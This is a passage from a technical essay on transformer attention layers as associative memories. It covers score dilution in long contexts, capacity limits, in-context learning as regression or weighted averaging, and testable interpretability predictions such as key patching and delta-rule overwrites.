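$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + k e^{s-\Delta}} = \frac{1}{1 + k e^{-\Delta}}.$$

To keep 90 percent, the competitors' total weight $k e^{-\Delta}$ can be at most $1/9$, so the lead must be at least $\Delta = \ln(9k)$. That is 2.2 against one competitor, 6.3 against 63 and 16 against a million. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, derive the same formula as a pair of bounds and call the loss of attention to near-ties "score dilution". (Many models also use rotary position codes, which make the lead depend on distance in the text.)

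The lead depends on how similar the keys are. If the query equals the right key, all keys have the typical length $\sqrt{d_k}$, and each competitor has cosine $c$ with the right key, then

$$\Delta = \sqrt{d_k}\,(1-c).$$

With $d_k = 128$ and $c = 0.6$, the lead is 4.5, and the right item keeps 90 percent of the attention weight only if it has at most 10 competitors. With random keys, it could have about 5,500. A softmax head can therefore retrieve the right item from a long list of unrelated facts and still mix up a dozen facts about similar names.

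Measurements in a pretrained model show a similar difference. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, gave Llama-3.1-8B questions with one passage that contained the answer and many that didn't. In the small share of heads that gave the answer passage the highest scores, its score was 7 to 10 higher than that of repeated filler about green grass and blue sky, but only 2 to 3 higher than that of passages on the same topic as the question. By the formula for single items, a lead of 8.5 gives the right item 83 percent of the attention against a thousand competitors, while a lead of 2.5 gives it 55 percent against ten.

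The average difference between the two leads was 5.83, so a token of a related passage drew about 340 times as much attention as a token of filler. If related passages made up a tenth of the distracting text, they would draw about 97 percent of the attention going to that text. Most of the harm should therefore come from the first few related passages, and accuracy fell roughly this way. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the first tenth of the filler with related passages caused 58 percent of the total loss in accuracy.

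The simple remedy implied by the formula, multiplying all scores by a constant above 1 to increase every lead, can reduce accuracy. When Gao and colleagues divided the scores by 0.9, accuracy fell at every mixture of filler and related passages. They attribute this to training having tuned the rest of the model to the original scores. Within the head, sharpening also takes attention away from the right item if a wrong one scores higher. With two items and the wrong one leading by 1, doubling the scores reduces the right item's share of attention from 27 to 12 percent. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) distinguishes failures in which one distractor outscores the target from those in which many weaker ones add up, and warns that a sharper softmax can commit too strongly to the wrong item.

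### Attention spread thin over long texts

If an attention head scores the right item above the others by a fixed margin, that item's share of attention must approach zero as the text grows. Bansal and colleagues tested whether Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters could find one planted error in program code or in a log of bank transactions. They kept the error the same and added surrounding text. Accuracy fell sharply, and letting the model write out its reasoning before answering helped less and less as the text grew. Reasoning tokens read the context through the same attention layers, so a single read can carry the needed value only in proportion to the attention that value receives.

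In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined the failure inside a model at a much larger scale. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to name the document in its context that answers a question. Its accuracy on web-search questions fell from 95.8 percent with 500 documents to 0.2 percent with 10,000 documents (about a million tokens).

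Their model processes each document separately, so a document's keys and values are the same however many others are present. The loss must come from reading, including the earlier reads that help form the query. In one late layer, the right document's contribution fell from 0.91 to 0.01 of the length of the attention output. The output itself became only 36 percent shorter, so the irrelevant values did not cancel out as random ones would.

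Some heads still found the right document when the model as a whole did not. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer ranked it first for 33 percent of the questions, while the model named it for only 19 percent. Dilution thus explains part of the failure, but not all of it, because at the largest scale, 10,000 documents, at least one head ranked the right document first for only 8 percent of the questions.

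Because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of items, Gollapudi and colleagues also trained a version that scales its scores by a multiple of $\log N$, where $N$ is the number of documents. Accuracy at 10,000 documents rose to about 17 percent, although the right document still received only 2 percent of the attention in that layer. Dropping all but the 256 highest-scoring documents partway through the model raised accuracy to 19 percent, nearly closing the gap with a conventional search system built from the same base model, which reached 20 percent.

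Another option is to replace the softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses entmax, which gives low-scoring items a weight of exactly zero. With entmax, the lead that relevant items need over the rest no longer grows with the length of the text, provided the number of relevant items stays fixed.

Bansal and colleagues stored the keys and values of a long text once, then briefly trained only the matrices that produce queries, using short passages from the text. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average scores on two sets of long-text tasks by 12.6 and 14.1 points. The gains are fairly good evidence that the stored keys and values contained usable information that the original queries had not retrieved, though training on the text may also have helped in other ways. The method goes beyond in-context learning as defined here, because it changes weights.

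### How much key dimension selection requires

A head can select the right item only if training has built suitable matches into its query and key matrices. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) studies how many such matches one layer can hold. Each of $m$ items has one fixed partner, and the layer must find that partner whenever it is in the context. Capacity here is the number of relations stored in the slow weights, not the number of pairs in the prompt. Adler measures the layer's size by its total key dimension $D_K$, which is $d_k$ times the number of heads.

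A counting argument gives a lower limit on $D_K$. The query and key matrices contain $2 d_{\text{model}} D_K$ numbers, where $d_{\text{model}}$ is the length of the token vectors. The matrices must be able to distinguish every possible assignment of partners, so if each number holds a fixed amount of information, $D_K$ must be at least of the order of $m \log m / d_{\text{model}}$.

For softmax attention, Adler constructs a layer that needs only one more logarithm:

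$$D_K \sim \frac{m}{d_{\text{model}}} (\log m)^2.$$

The extra factor comes from competition between items. Attention divides dot products by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the width of each head, so the right item's lead grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{d_k}$. That lead has to grow with the logarithm of the number of competing items, so $d_k$ has to grow with the square of that logarithm.

The construction divides the items among $m/d_{\text{model}}$ heads. When there are more items than dimensions, their vectors overlap, and a head responsible for many items picks up noise from all of them. Within the same design, a single head would need a total key dimension of the order of $(m/d_{\text{model}})^2 \log m$, which is much larger when $m$ far exceeds $d_{\text{model}}$. (Adler doesn't rule out a better design for a single head.)

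He also trained a complete one-layer transformer on 6,144 words, using fixed word vectors from GPT-2. The model had to recall a word's learned partner, find the pair in the context that contained this partner, and output the other member of that pair. All the information was at one position, so no query needed to attend to several places. With a total key dimension of 512, models with several heads approached perfect accuracy, while single-head models either failed completely or levelled off at about 81 percent.

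Linear and softmax attention respond in opposite ways to the number of heads. When Zhong and colleagues trained a 12-layer model of GPT-2's smallest size, merging all the heads in each layer into one wide head improved its predictions with linear attention and worsened them with the exponential. We would expect this if a linear memory is limited mainly by how many pairs it can hold, while softmax attention benefits more from having several separate ways to match a query with its key.

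## From recalling pairs to learning from examples

In the locker prompt, the right answer is one of the stored values, but the answer to a few-shot prompt often appears nowhere in the prompt. After "3 gives 6, 5 gives 10, 4 gives", the right continuation is 8, which is not a stored value, so a lookup can't return it. Memory writes can explain this kind of in-context learning only if the layer also returns sensible values for keys it has never stored.

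### Writes as regression

Regression means fitting a function that predicts values from keys. The matrix $S$ of a fixed-size memory defines such a function, since it maps any key $k$ to a predicted value $kS$. For a new pair $(k_t, v_t)$, half the squared error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\|v_t - k_t S\|^2$. Its gradient with respect to $S$ is $-k_t^\top (v_t - k_t S)$, so a gradient descent step of size $\beta_t$ is a delta-rule write. A layer that makes a sequence of these writes is therefore doing online regression, fitting a linear function to the pairs in the prompt with one gradient step per pair.

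Suppose each value is a single number, equal to twice the key's first coordinate plus three times its second. The layer writes 2 under the key $(1, 0)$ and 3 under $(0, 1)$, so the memory holds the formula's two coefficients. The query $(0.6, 0.8)$ returns $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 3 = 3.6$, the right answer for a key the layer never stored. In the locker prompt, such a read would return only crosstalk, a mixture of two people's colours. Overlap between keys causes errors when the values are unrelated, but lets the memory generalise when similar keys have related values.

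The fit is worse when the example keys overlap. Suppose the second example is $(0.6, 0.8)$ with the value 3.6, which still follows the formula. The additive rule then ends up with the coefficients 4.16 and 2.88, and the delta rule at full strength ends up with 3.44 and 1.92. A second pass over both examples would bring the delta rule's coefficients to about 2.52 and 2.61, and further passes would converge on the correct values, 2 and 3. Since a layer processes each token only once, we should expect a delta-rule layer to learn more from a prompt that repeats its examples.

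Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, extend this idea to most attention layers. In their framework, a layer fits a function to the key-value pairs so far and applies it to the query. Layers differ in how much weight they give each pair, what kind of function they fit, and how thoroughly they fit it. If the rows of $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values, and the keys vary in every direction, the best linear fit is

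$$S = (K^\top K)^{-1} K^\top V.$$

Linear attention computes only $K^\top V$, which is one gradient step on all the pairs at once, starting from an empty memory. It leaves out the correction for correlations between the dimensions of the keys. Decay corresponds to a regression that gives older pairs less weight.

Wang and colleagues measured how much this shortcut hurts associative recall with 64-dimensional keys. Linear attention solved the task perfectly with 64 pairs, regardless of sequence length, but not with 128. A layer that computed the best linear fit solved it with 128 pairs too. A layer can recall more pairs than the keys have dimensions because the task only requires it to identify the right value, not reconstruct it exactly.

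### Softmax attention as an average over examples

Softmax attention doesn't fit a matrix. Wang and colleagues show that it returns the single vector $m$ that minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\, \|v_i - m\|^2,$$

where the weight $w_i$ is the exponential of the match between the query and key $i$. The solution is the weighted average of the values, an estimator that statisticians use to smooth data. (The match with the statistical method is exact if all keys and queries have the same length.)

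A softmax read returns a weighted average of the stored answers, so its output can't lie outside their range. After "1 gives 2, 2 gives 4, 3 gives", it returns at most 4, while a linear fit predicts 6. A transformer can still get the answer right by combining several heads and layers.

Averaging can also have an advantage when the data change partway through. Wang and colleagues had several untrained layers predict a series of vectors whose behaviour changed a quarter of the way through. Softmax attention adapted quickly because the old keys were unlike the new ones and so got little weight. The best unweighted linear fit had a high error for the rest of the series.

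For some tasks, an average over examples is the best possible answer. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, studied prompts that contain many clean vectors from an unknown distribution, followed by one noisy vector $\tilde{x}$ that the model has to restore. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all possible clean vectors, each weighted by its probability given $\tilde{x}$. For Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, a candidate $x$ gets a weight proportional to $\exp(-\|x - \tilde{x}\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$ times its original probability. If all clean vectors have the same length, the first factor simplifies to $\exp(x \cdot \tilde{x}/\sigma^2)$ times a constant. Using the $L$ clean vectors in the prompt as a sample of the candidates then gives

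$$\hat{x} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{L} \exp(x_i \cdot \tilde{x}/\sigma^2)\, x_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{L} \exp(x_j \cdot \tilde{x}/\sigma^2)}.$$

This is softmax attention with the clean vectors as both keys and values. Smart and colleagues prove that it converges to the optimal guess as the number of examples grows. The formula also determines how sharp the attention should be. With more noise, $\sigma^2$ is larger, so the head should spread its attention over more examples.

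They also trained one-layer models on prompts with 500 clean vectors of 16 dimensions. In one task the vectors lay in a random 8-dimensional subspace, and a linear attention layer reached the theoretical minimum error. The theory requires the product of two scale factors in the layer to be 1/3, and in the trained layer it was 0.327. In Hopfield terms, the layer takes one step down an energy landscape that the prompt defines. Continuing to the bottom would give a worse answer, because the query would settle on one of the clean vectors or on a spurious low point.

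Alemanno (2026), in *Attention over noisy examples*, finds a similar advantage for a single step. In his model, the keys are corrupted copies of binary patterns that the layer never receives in clean form. The query is a fresh corrupted copy, and one softmax step followed by rounding should restore the original. The result depends on $\beta$, the factor that multiplies the scores:

- At low $\beta$, copies of the other patterns get most of the attention, and crosstalk hides the right pattern.
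- In a middle range, most of the useful signal comes from many copies of the right pattern, and the layer takes something close to a majority vote at each position.
- At high $\beta$, nearly all the attention goes to the closest stored copy, and the layer returns that copy with its errors.

One simulation used 100 patterns of 1,000 positions, with 16 copies of each, and each copy was right at about 75 percent of positions. At the best $\beta$, the output was right at 96 percent of positions, close to the 99 percent that a true majority vote would achieve. At high $\beta$, this fell to about 77 percent. Alemanno puts the start of the copying regime at

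$$\beta \sqrt{N(1 - r^2)} \approx \sqrt{2 \ln M},$$

where $N$ is the number of positions, $M$ is the number of copies, and $r$ measures their quality, from 0 for random copies to 1 for perfect ones. The middle range widens with the size of the patterns. The highest useful $\beta$ was about four times the lowest with 250 positions, and ten times with 4,000.

A head that has to pick one fact out of thousands needs the right key to score far above the others, and under that condition Alemanno's layer copies a single example. We should therefore expect some tension between recalling facts and averaging examples within one head, although different heads can specialise. When Alemanno trained a head of this kind to restore corrupted examples, the learned $\beta$ was 2.4 to 10 times higher than the best value for recovering the underlying patterns.

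Sharp attention can also generalise well, however. When Alemanno stored 256 images of each handwritten digit and classified new ones, accuracy peaked at 90 percent, with the attention within the right class concentrated on only two or three images. Comparing each new image with a majority-vote image for each digit gave 71 percent. People write the same digit in different ways, so a few close examples were more useful than an average of all of them.

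### When examples only identify the task

Some few-shot prompts don't look like regression. Given "France, Paris. Japan, Tokyo. Peru,", a language model can answer "Lima", though neither stored value ("Paris" or "Tokyo") is close to that answer. The model learned in training that Lima is Peru's capital, and the examples only show which fact about Peru to give.

Research on task vectors supports this interpretation. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as suggesting that language models compress the examples in a prompt into a vector that represents the task. Adding such a vector to the model's activations makes it perform the task on new queries. If one vector can replace all the examples, the individual pairs may no longer matter once the model has computed it.

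This objection is stronger for softmax attention, which stores every pair separately, than for a fixed-size memory, which also compresses them. In the regression example above, two numbers could summarise any number of pairs. But neither kind of memory can return "Lima" if the attention layers store only what the prompt contains.

One reply is that the examples change which long-term memory the model retrieves. Zhao (2023), in *In-Context Exemplars as Clues to Retrieving from Large Associative Memory*, proposed an early version based on Hopfield networks and used it to suggest how to choose better examples. Wu, Hsiao and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning as Conditioned Associative Memory Retrieval*, exactly solved the case of a one-layer attention model doing linear regression on Gaussian data. They showed that the examples reshape the energy landscape of a Hopfield network, so the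 same query can lead to a different answer after different examples. They connected this with a statistical account by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, in which an ideally trained model averages over the possible explanations of the examples.

Choraria and colleagues give the context a separate role from the query. They score each stored memory by its similarity to the query plus $\lambda$ times a gate that the context sets. The right memory needs the same lead over its competitors as in ordinary softmax attention, but that lead is now $\Delta_{\text{raw}} + \lambda\, \Delta_{\text{gate}}$, where $\Delta_{\text{raw}}$ is its lead in similarity and $\Delta_{\text{gate}}$ is its lead in the gates. "Peru" alone might match "Lima", "Spanish" and "Andes" about equally well. The examples in the context would then have to provide almost the whole lead,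 through gates that favour capitals.

Choraria and colleagues tested an approximate version on Llama-3-8B. They report that the examples first narrow down the relevant memories and the query then picks one of them. This fits the evidence on task vectors, since a task vector could act as the gate. It also changes the original account considerably, because the answer now comes from associations in the trained weights and the prompt supplies only part of the address. The proposed model doesn't cover how earlier layers turn a list of pairs into the gate, and temporary key-value memories might still be involved in that step.

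### Context as a change to the next layer

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe another kind of write, one that changes the feed-forward block after the attention layer. Let $a$ be the attention layer's output for a token without the context, $a'$ its output with the context, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the feed-forward block. The simplest version of their result ignores the skip connections that carry each layer's input past it. They look for a change $\Delta W$ that has the same effect as the context:

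$$a\,(W + \Delta W) = a'\,W.$$

Of all the matrices that satisfy this equation, the one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

$$\Delta W = \frac{a^\top (a' - a)\, W}{\|a\|^2}.$$

To check this, we can multiply the change by $a$ on the left. The factor $a a^\top$ equals $\|a\|^2$ and cancels, leaving $(a' - a)W$, which is the difference that the context makes. The change has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row, so it has the same form as a single key-value write, with $a/\|a\|^2$ as the key and $(a' - a)W$ as the value.

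The model never performs this write, however. Dherin and colleagues call the change "implicit" because the model computes $a'$ directly and leaves $W$ as it is. By contrast, a linear attention layer does add each pair to its matrix, and a softmax layer adds each pair to its key-value cache, and both keep what they add for every later query. $\Delta W$ is also different for every query token, and it combines the whole context into one product instead of adding one product for each pair. A researcher can probe or patch the matrix or the cache, but can calculate $\Delta W$ only by comparing a run with the context to one without it.

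For linear attention, the implicit change contains the ordinary memory. The context adds $qS$ to the output, so

$$\Delta W = \frac{a^\top q\, S\, W}{\|a\|^2}.$$

The model reads $S$ with the query. The formula then expresses the result as a change to the next layer's weights, without adding any storage.

Dherin and colleagues checked a full version of the formula, with skip connections, in a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression. The original and rewritten computations agreed to about one part in a million. In a one-layer model, they also approximated the changes for many queries with a single fixed change. Fitting it to more queries, up to 100, made it work better on new ones. A fixed change like this would be a real write, since it could replace the context, but the researchers had to construct it themselves. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*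 (2025) extends the formula and suggests applying it to models trained on language as a next step.

### Does the account only redescribe attention?

The formula for $\Delta W$ holds for any weights, including those of an untrained model that can't learn from its prompt. It also holds if a recurrent network replaces the attention layer. The formula therefore can't explain why one model learns in context and another doesn't. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their description of the implicit changes as gradient descent. Any series of additive changes to a matrix counts as a series of gradient steps if one can choose the loss afterward.

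The objection applies to memory writes too. A linear attention layer adds up products of keys and values whatever those vectors represent, so the algebra holds even for a layer that stores nothing useful. What the layer learns depends on the trained matrices that produce the keys and values. In the recall test by Wang and colleagues, each token's key had to describe the token before it. They used a short convolution, which mixes in the preceding tokens, to make this possible, and they note that removing the convolution from recurrent language models severely hurts performance.

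The algebra still makes predictions that experiments can test once the keys are known. As the theory predicts, Wang and colleagues' layer with 64-dimensional keys was no longer perfect at 128 pairs, and the best linear fit fixed the failure. So the account does more than redescribe attention when researchers can measure or control the keys and values. Otherwise, almost any success or failure would be compatible with it.

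A useful account should also suggest better designs. In *Associative memory inspires improvements for in-context learning*, Burns, Fukai and Earls (2024) built a one-layer memory without trained weights. Its task was to fill in the missing label at the end of a sequence of object-label pairs, in which each object looked slightly different each time. Each key combined a token with the one before it, and the values were the tokens themselves. The memory completed the final pair almost perfectly when the token vectors had at least 50 dimensions.

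In this memory the values carry the original input unchanged, so Burns and colleagues added a similar path to a two-layer transformer. The first layer's values went straight into the second layer's values:

$$V_2 = X W_2^v + V_1,$$

where $X$ is the second layer's input and $W_2^v$ its value matrix. The model learned to do the task in context earlier in training than an ordinary transformer, and earlier than versions with the same connection between keys or queries. Language models with 8 million and 1 billion parameters also improved. This is modest evidence for the account. As Burns and colleagues point out, the extra connection also gives training another route for its error signals, which could help for reasons unrelated to memory.

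### Layers that learn with the wrong sign

The most direct evidence against the memory account comes from test-time-training layers, which extend the delta rule. Their memory is a small neural network, which the layer trains by gradient steps to map each key to its value as it processes the text. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these layers work by memorising pairs.

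They retrained models from scratch with gradient ascent instead of descent, so every write worsened the fit to the stored pairs. A language model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, improved slightly from 16.43 to 16.19. When they instead replaced every query with the token's own key, which should ruin a lookup, perplexity was 16.18. Taking extra gradient steps in a trained model improved the fit but made predictions worse. Models for image classification and rendering new views of a scene gave similar results.

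Liu and colleagues explain this by rewriting the layer as linear attention. Their models measure fit by the dot product of the network's output and the value. For a memory with a single matrix, a descent step then adds $k^\top v$ and an ascent step subtracts it. The other trained weights can reverse the sign, so ascent does no harm. Extra steps do harm because the rest of the model was trained with a particular number of steps. The query result occurs because the small network changes between the write and the read, so the same vector can still produce an effective key that differs from the effective query.

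Liu and colleagues conclude that these layers mix features rather than store and retrieve them. But their rewritten layer still sums products of keys and values and multiplies the sum by a query, so it is an associative memory in the sense used here. Their results are stronger evidence against the idea that fitting the pairs more closely makes a layer better. The result of replacing the query is harder to reconcile with recall by matching addresses. However, perplexity is an average over all tokens, so it could stay the same even if the model recalled fewer specific facts.

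The sign argument also works less well for the delta rule, which uses the squared error. Suppose a layer writes "red" and then "white" under the same key at full strength. Gradient descent leaves only white stored. Gradient ascent leaves $-(2\,v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{white}})$, so even after a change of sign the outdated colour is twice as strong as the new one. Repeating Liu and colleagues' test on a delta-rule model, using facts that change, would show whether the model depends on correcting its stored values.

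### Gradient descent in pretrained transformers

A delta-rule layer takes gradient steps by design. The claim that ordinary transformers learn in context by gradient descent is separate. As Wang and colleagues point out, an ordinary transformer would improve its solution from layer to layer, not from token to token, and it would have to learn the procedure during training.

The evidence for this comes mainly from simplified models trained on regression. Dherin and colleagues show that suitable weights make one linear attention layer equivalent to a single gradient step on the squared error of the examples in the prompt. This proves that such weights exist, but not that training a language model produces them. They also compared the implicit changes in a transformer trained on linear regression with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. Both reduced the error similarly, and the changes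 pointed in similar directions. This is stronger evidence than the algebra alone, but the model was trained only on regression.

Researchers dispute whether the result extends to language models. In a 2024 position paper, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi question whether pretrained transformers learn in context by gradient descent at all. The memory account doesn't depend on the answer, because a softmax layer can recall a stated fact or average over noisy examples in a single read, without a gradient step for each example.

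## What the theory predicts that interpretability tools should find

Some claims about attention layers follow directly from the layer's formula, so no experiment could refute them. For example, a linear attention read is always a mixture of stored values, so finding a mixture in a recorded read tests nothing. Qiao therefore labels each claim as derived, if it follows from the update rule by algebra, or measured, if the result could have been different. Only measured results on trained models are evidence about how those models work.

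Blocking, an effect known from animal learning, distinguishes the delta rule from the additive rule. Suppose a head has stored "red" under key A and then receives "red" under A and B combined. The additive rule stores "red" under B too. The delta rule writes very little because the memory already returns "red", so B alone later returns almost nothing. After $p$ earlier writes under A at strength $\beta$, the response to B is weaker by exactly $1-(1-\beta)^p$ than if those writes had used an unrelated key. With eight writes at strength 0.3, that is 94 percent. A trained model produces its own keys and write strengths, which could remove the effect. In Qiao's trained one-layer models, it shrank to about 8 percent with the delta rule, compared with 0.2 percent with the additive rule.

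The memory account makes six predictions, most of which differ between the two kinds of memory:

| | Fixed-size memory | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Blends of stored values | A competing stored value |
| Effect of key similarity on confusions | Proportional | Exponential |
| Errors depend on | Number of pairs relative to state size | Score gaps and number of competitors |
| Value that the model fails to return | Gone, if a delta-rule write replaced it | Still in the cache |
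| Patching keys | Works only before the write | Works until the read, and better than patching values |
| Removing one head | Small average effect | Small average effect |

Most of the softmax column comes from *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which studies prompts that change the same fact several times. Qiao covers similarity for both kinds of memory, and load and erasure for fixed-size memories. The remaining entries are inferences from the algebra: how blends affect a model's answers, when patching works in a fixed-size memory, and what removing a head should do.

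### Which wrong answer comes back

A language model outputs one word at a time, so a blend of stored values inside a head shows up in the answer only if some other word matches the blend better than the stored values do. Suppose the vectors for red and blue are at right angles and the vector for purple lies halfway between them, with a dot product of 0.71 with each, though real colour words need not be arranged this way. If a fixed-size memory returns red plus 0.6 times blue, then purple scores 1.13, red 1 and blue 0.6, so the model outputs purple even though it was not in the prompt.

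In softmax attention the two weights add up to 1, so purple always scores 0.71. A stored colour beats purple once it has more than 71 percent of the attention, which requires its attention score to be about 0.9 higher than the other colour's. So softmax attention can also blend the two colours, but only when their attention scores are close.

An overloaded memory should return words that are absent from the prompt, even when the stored values are unrelated. With 1,000 random pairs in a 128-by-128 additive memory, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.28 for wrong stored values and 0.26 for words the head never stored. Because these spreads are similar and a vocabulary contains far more absent words than stored ones, most errors should be absent words. Researchers can test this by adding pairs to the prompt and counting the wrong answers that do not appear in it. If an overloaded fixed-size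 memory still returned almost only stored values, crosstalk alone could not explain its errors.

Hybrid models allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can keep only the fixed-size state or only the key-value cache from the prompt. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) introduced this method in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* and found blend-like errors when they kept only the state. They also conclude that the state in these models doesn't work as a lookup table at all. If they are right, predictions about lookup errors don't apply to it.

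Key similarity should determine which stored items the model confuses. If two wrong keys have cosines of 0.3 and 0.6 with the query, the closer one contributes twice as much to the read in linear attention. In softmax attention, with 128 dimensions and vectors of typical length, it gets 30 times as much weight. Qiao notes that the exponential relation between similarity and weight holds until one item has most of the attention, after which the response levels off.

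To test this, a researcher can measure how closely the query matches each key in a list of names, and check whether the model's wrong answers are the colours of the best-matching wrong names. It would count against the account if these matches predicted the errors no better than chance. Similarity between the names is a poor substitute for these measurements, because training can separate the keys of similar things. In a toy simulation in *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025), training a small softmax memory to tell two classes apart moved their keys into opposite quadrants of the plane.

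*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) makes the same prediction for facts in the trained weights, namely that the overlap between the keys of old and new subjects determines which old facts new training disturbs.

### What makes errors more frequent

For a fixed-size memory, the number of pairs matters only relative to the size of the state. Doubling the dimensions of keys and values from 64 to 128 should double the capacity for faithful reconstruction. If the model only has to identify the right value, the additive threshold, $8\,n\ln n = d^2$, rises from about 110 pairs to about 350. Researchers can train models of several widths and find the load at which each begins to fail. If the memory does not decay and wider states still hold no more pairs, the account would be wrong about what limits capacity. In a memory that decays, the decay rate sets the limit.

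For softmax attention, the width of the head shouldn't predict errors once the attention scores are known. Researchers can record the scores when the model answers, then measure the right item's lead and count its close competitors. Unrelated text should cause far fewer errors than the same amount of text about similar facts. If both kinds of text caused the same number of errors, or if errors rose with length while the leads and the number of close competitors stayed the same, competition between keys would not explain the errors.

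### Stored but out of reach

When someone fails to recall a word, the memory may be gone or the person may be unable to find it. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, called a memory available if it is still stored and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the given conditions. They read lists of up to 48 words to 929 high-school students, introducing each group of words with its category, such as "weapons" before "bomb, cannon". During recall, half the students could see the category names.

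The category names helped most when the list had 48 words from 48 categories. Students given the names recalled 19.8 more words on average, an increase of 126 percent. Guessing from the category could explain only a small part of such gains. Both groups had heard the lists under the same conditions, so they must have stored the same information. The students without the names had therefore stored many words that they could not retrieve.

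The design works because the groups differ only at recall. Tulving and Pearlstone considered recognition tests less useful for this purpose, because the tester supplies the right item and the person only has to judge it. A probe has a similar weakness, because the researcher supplies the candidate answers and trains it on correct labels, so it may detect a trace too weak for the model to use. (Retraining the probe on shuffled labels checks that it isn't succeeding for some unrelated reason.) Reweighting attention when the model answers is closer to giving a person a category name, since it changes how the model reads the stored pairs without changing the pairs themselves.

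For softmax attention, the theory predicts that reweighting will often repair a wrong answer. The cache keeps every pair, so it contains the right value, and reweighting tests whether the model can use that value once the head attends to it. If sending more attention to the right entry rarely helped, the failure would lie elsewhere. The researcher has to know the right entry to do this, so the test also needs a control that sends the same amount of attention to random positions. Adding the answer directly to a late layer cannot replace this test because, as Guo and colleagues caution, such steering can favour the right answer without locating the original error.

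A delta-rule overwrite should leave nothing to find. If the memory holds "red" under a key $k$ of length 1, and the layer then writes "white" under the same key at full strength, the new matrix is

$$S_{\text{new}} = (I - k^\top k)\,S_{\text{old}} + k^\top v_{\text{white}}.$$

The factor $(I - k^\top k)$ turns $k^\top v_{\text{red}}$ into zero, so no query or probe can recover red from this matrix. But the erasure is complete only under these conditions. At a write strength of 0.9, a tenth of red remains. If the two keys have a cosine of 0.95 instead of 1, about 31 percent of red survives in a direction orthogonal to the new key. Researchers should therefore record the keys and write strengths before they predict what a probe will find. They should also probe each head's matrix separately, because another head may still store red.

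Qiao looked for remnants of a different kind by simulating the update rules alone. After storing a pair, Qiao repeatedly presented its key with an empty value, then wrote the pair once more. Under the delta rule, the response after this single write was 1.06 times the response for a new key, so almost nothing of the old pair remained. Under the additive rule, it was 11.04 times as large, because writing empty values had removed nothing.

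Gershman and colleagues argue that human forgetting is mostly a failure of retrieval and suggest that artificial networks may forget in the same way. After they trained a small network to classify handwritten digits and then clothes, its accuracy on digits fell from about 99 to 9 percent. The weights of such a network equal its initial weights plus a sum of key-value products, one for each training step. Multiplying the products from the digit task by a constant let the network classify digits again without retraining.

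This shows that a network can lose access to a skill that its weights still support. But a memory matrix can also lose information, because a later product can cancel an earlier one. In the locker example, the delta rule first adds "red" and then adds "white minus red", so the matrix contains only white even though both products are part of the sum. Gershman and colleagues could amplify the digit products because they knew which products those were, and the final weights alone don't reveal that.

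(*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a 2026 paper, draws a similar distinction for facts learned in training.)

### Where an intervention should work

If a softmax head fails because it attends to the wrong entry, changing the keys should help more than changing the values. Suppose the prompt says that Ruth's locker is red and later that it is white, and the head gives red 90 percent of its attention. A researcher can compare this failed run with a successful one in which the red locker belongs to Omar and the colours appear in the same places. The values in the two runs should be nearly the same, so patching them from the successful run into the failed one should change little. Patching the key of the outdated red entry makes that entry match a question about Ruth less well, which moves attention to white.

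Guo and colleagues use pairs of this kind and measure the recovery as

$$R = 100\,\frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{failed}}}{g_{\text{successful}} - g_{\text{failed}}},$$

where $g$ is the model's score for the current colour minus its score for the old one. A patch that fully restores the gap gives 100, and a patch that makes the error worse gives a negative number. If values gave a high $R$ and keys a low one, the fault would lie in the stored content. Patching should also include the query, since a faulty query can miss a perfectly good key.

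In a fixed-size memory, patching a key should change the answer only if the patch is made before the write. The write merges the key and value into one matrix, so by the time of the question there is no separate key left to replace, and patching it then should have no effect.

The prediction about removing heads is less specific, because the algebra doesn't determine how training distributes facts among them. Suppose eight heads contribute equally to recall. If every head stores every fact, removing one reduces each correct answer's lead by an eighth, and the model may still get everything right. If each head stores different facts, removing one erases an eighth of the facts and leaves the rest intact. The average loss in the lead is the same in both cases, so researchers need to measure the effect on each fact separately to distinguish them.

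Qiao shows that if each of $H$ heads fails with probability $p$, a layer of independent, fully redundant heads fails with probability $p^H$, while a layer that needs all of its heads fails with probability at most $Hp$. With eight heads and $p = 0.1$, the redundant layer fails one time in a hundred million, and the other fails up to 80 percent of the time. Error rates in Qiao's small trained models were far above the redundant figure, which favours the view that heads store different things.

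Removing one head would also have little effect if that head had nothing to do with recall. A more informative test is to remove increasingly large groups of heads that attend to the relevant facts, and compare the effect with that of removing random groups from the same layers. If removing the chosen groups had no more effect than removing the random ones, the researcher would have no evidence that those heads store the facts.

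### Other explanations for the same failures

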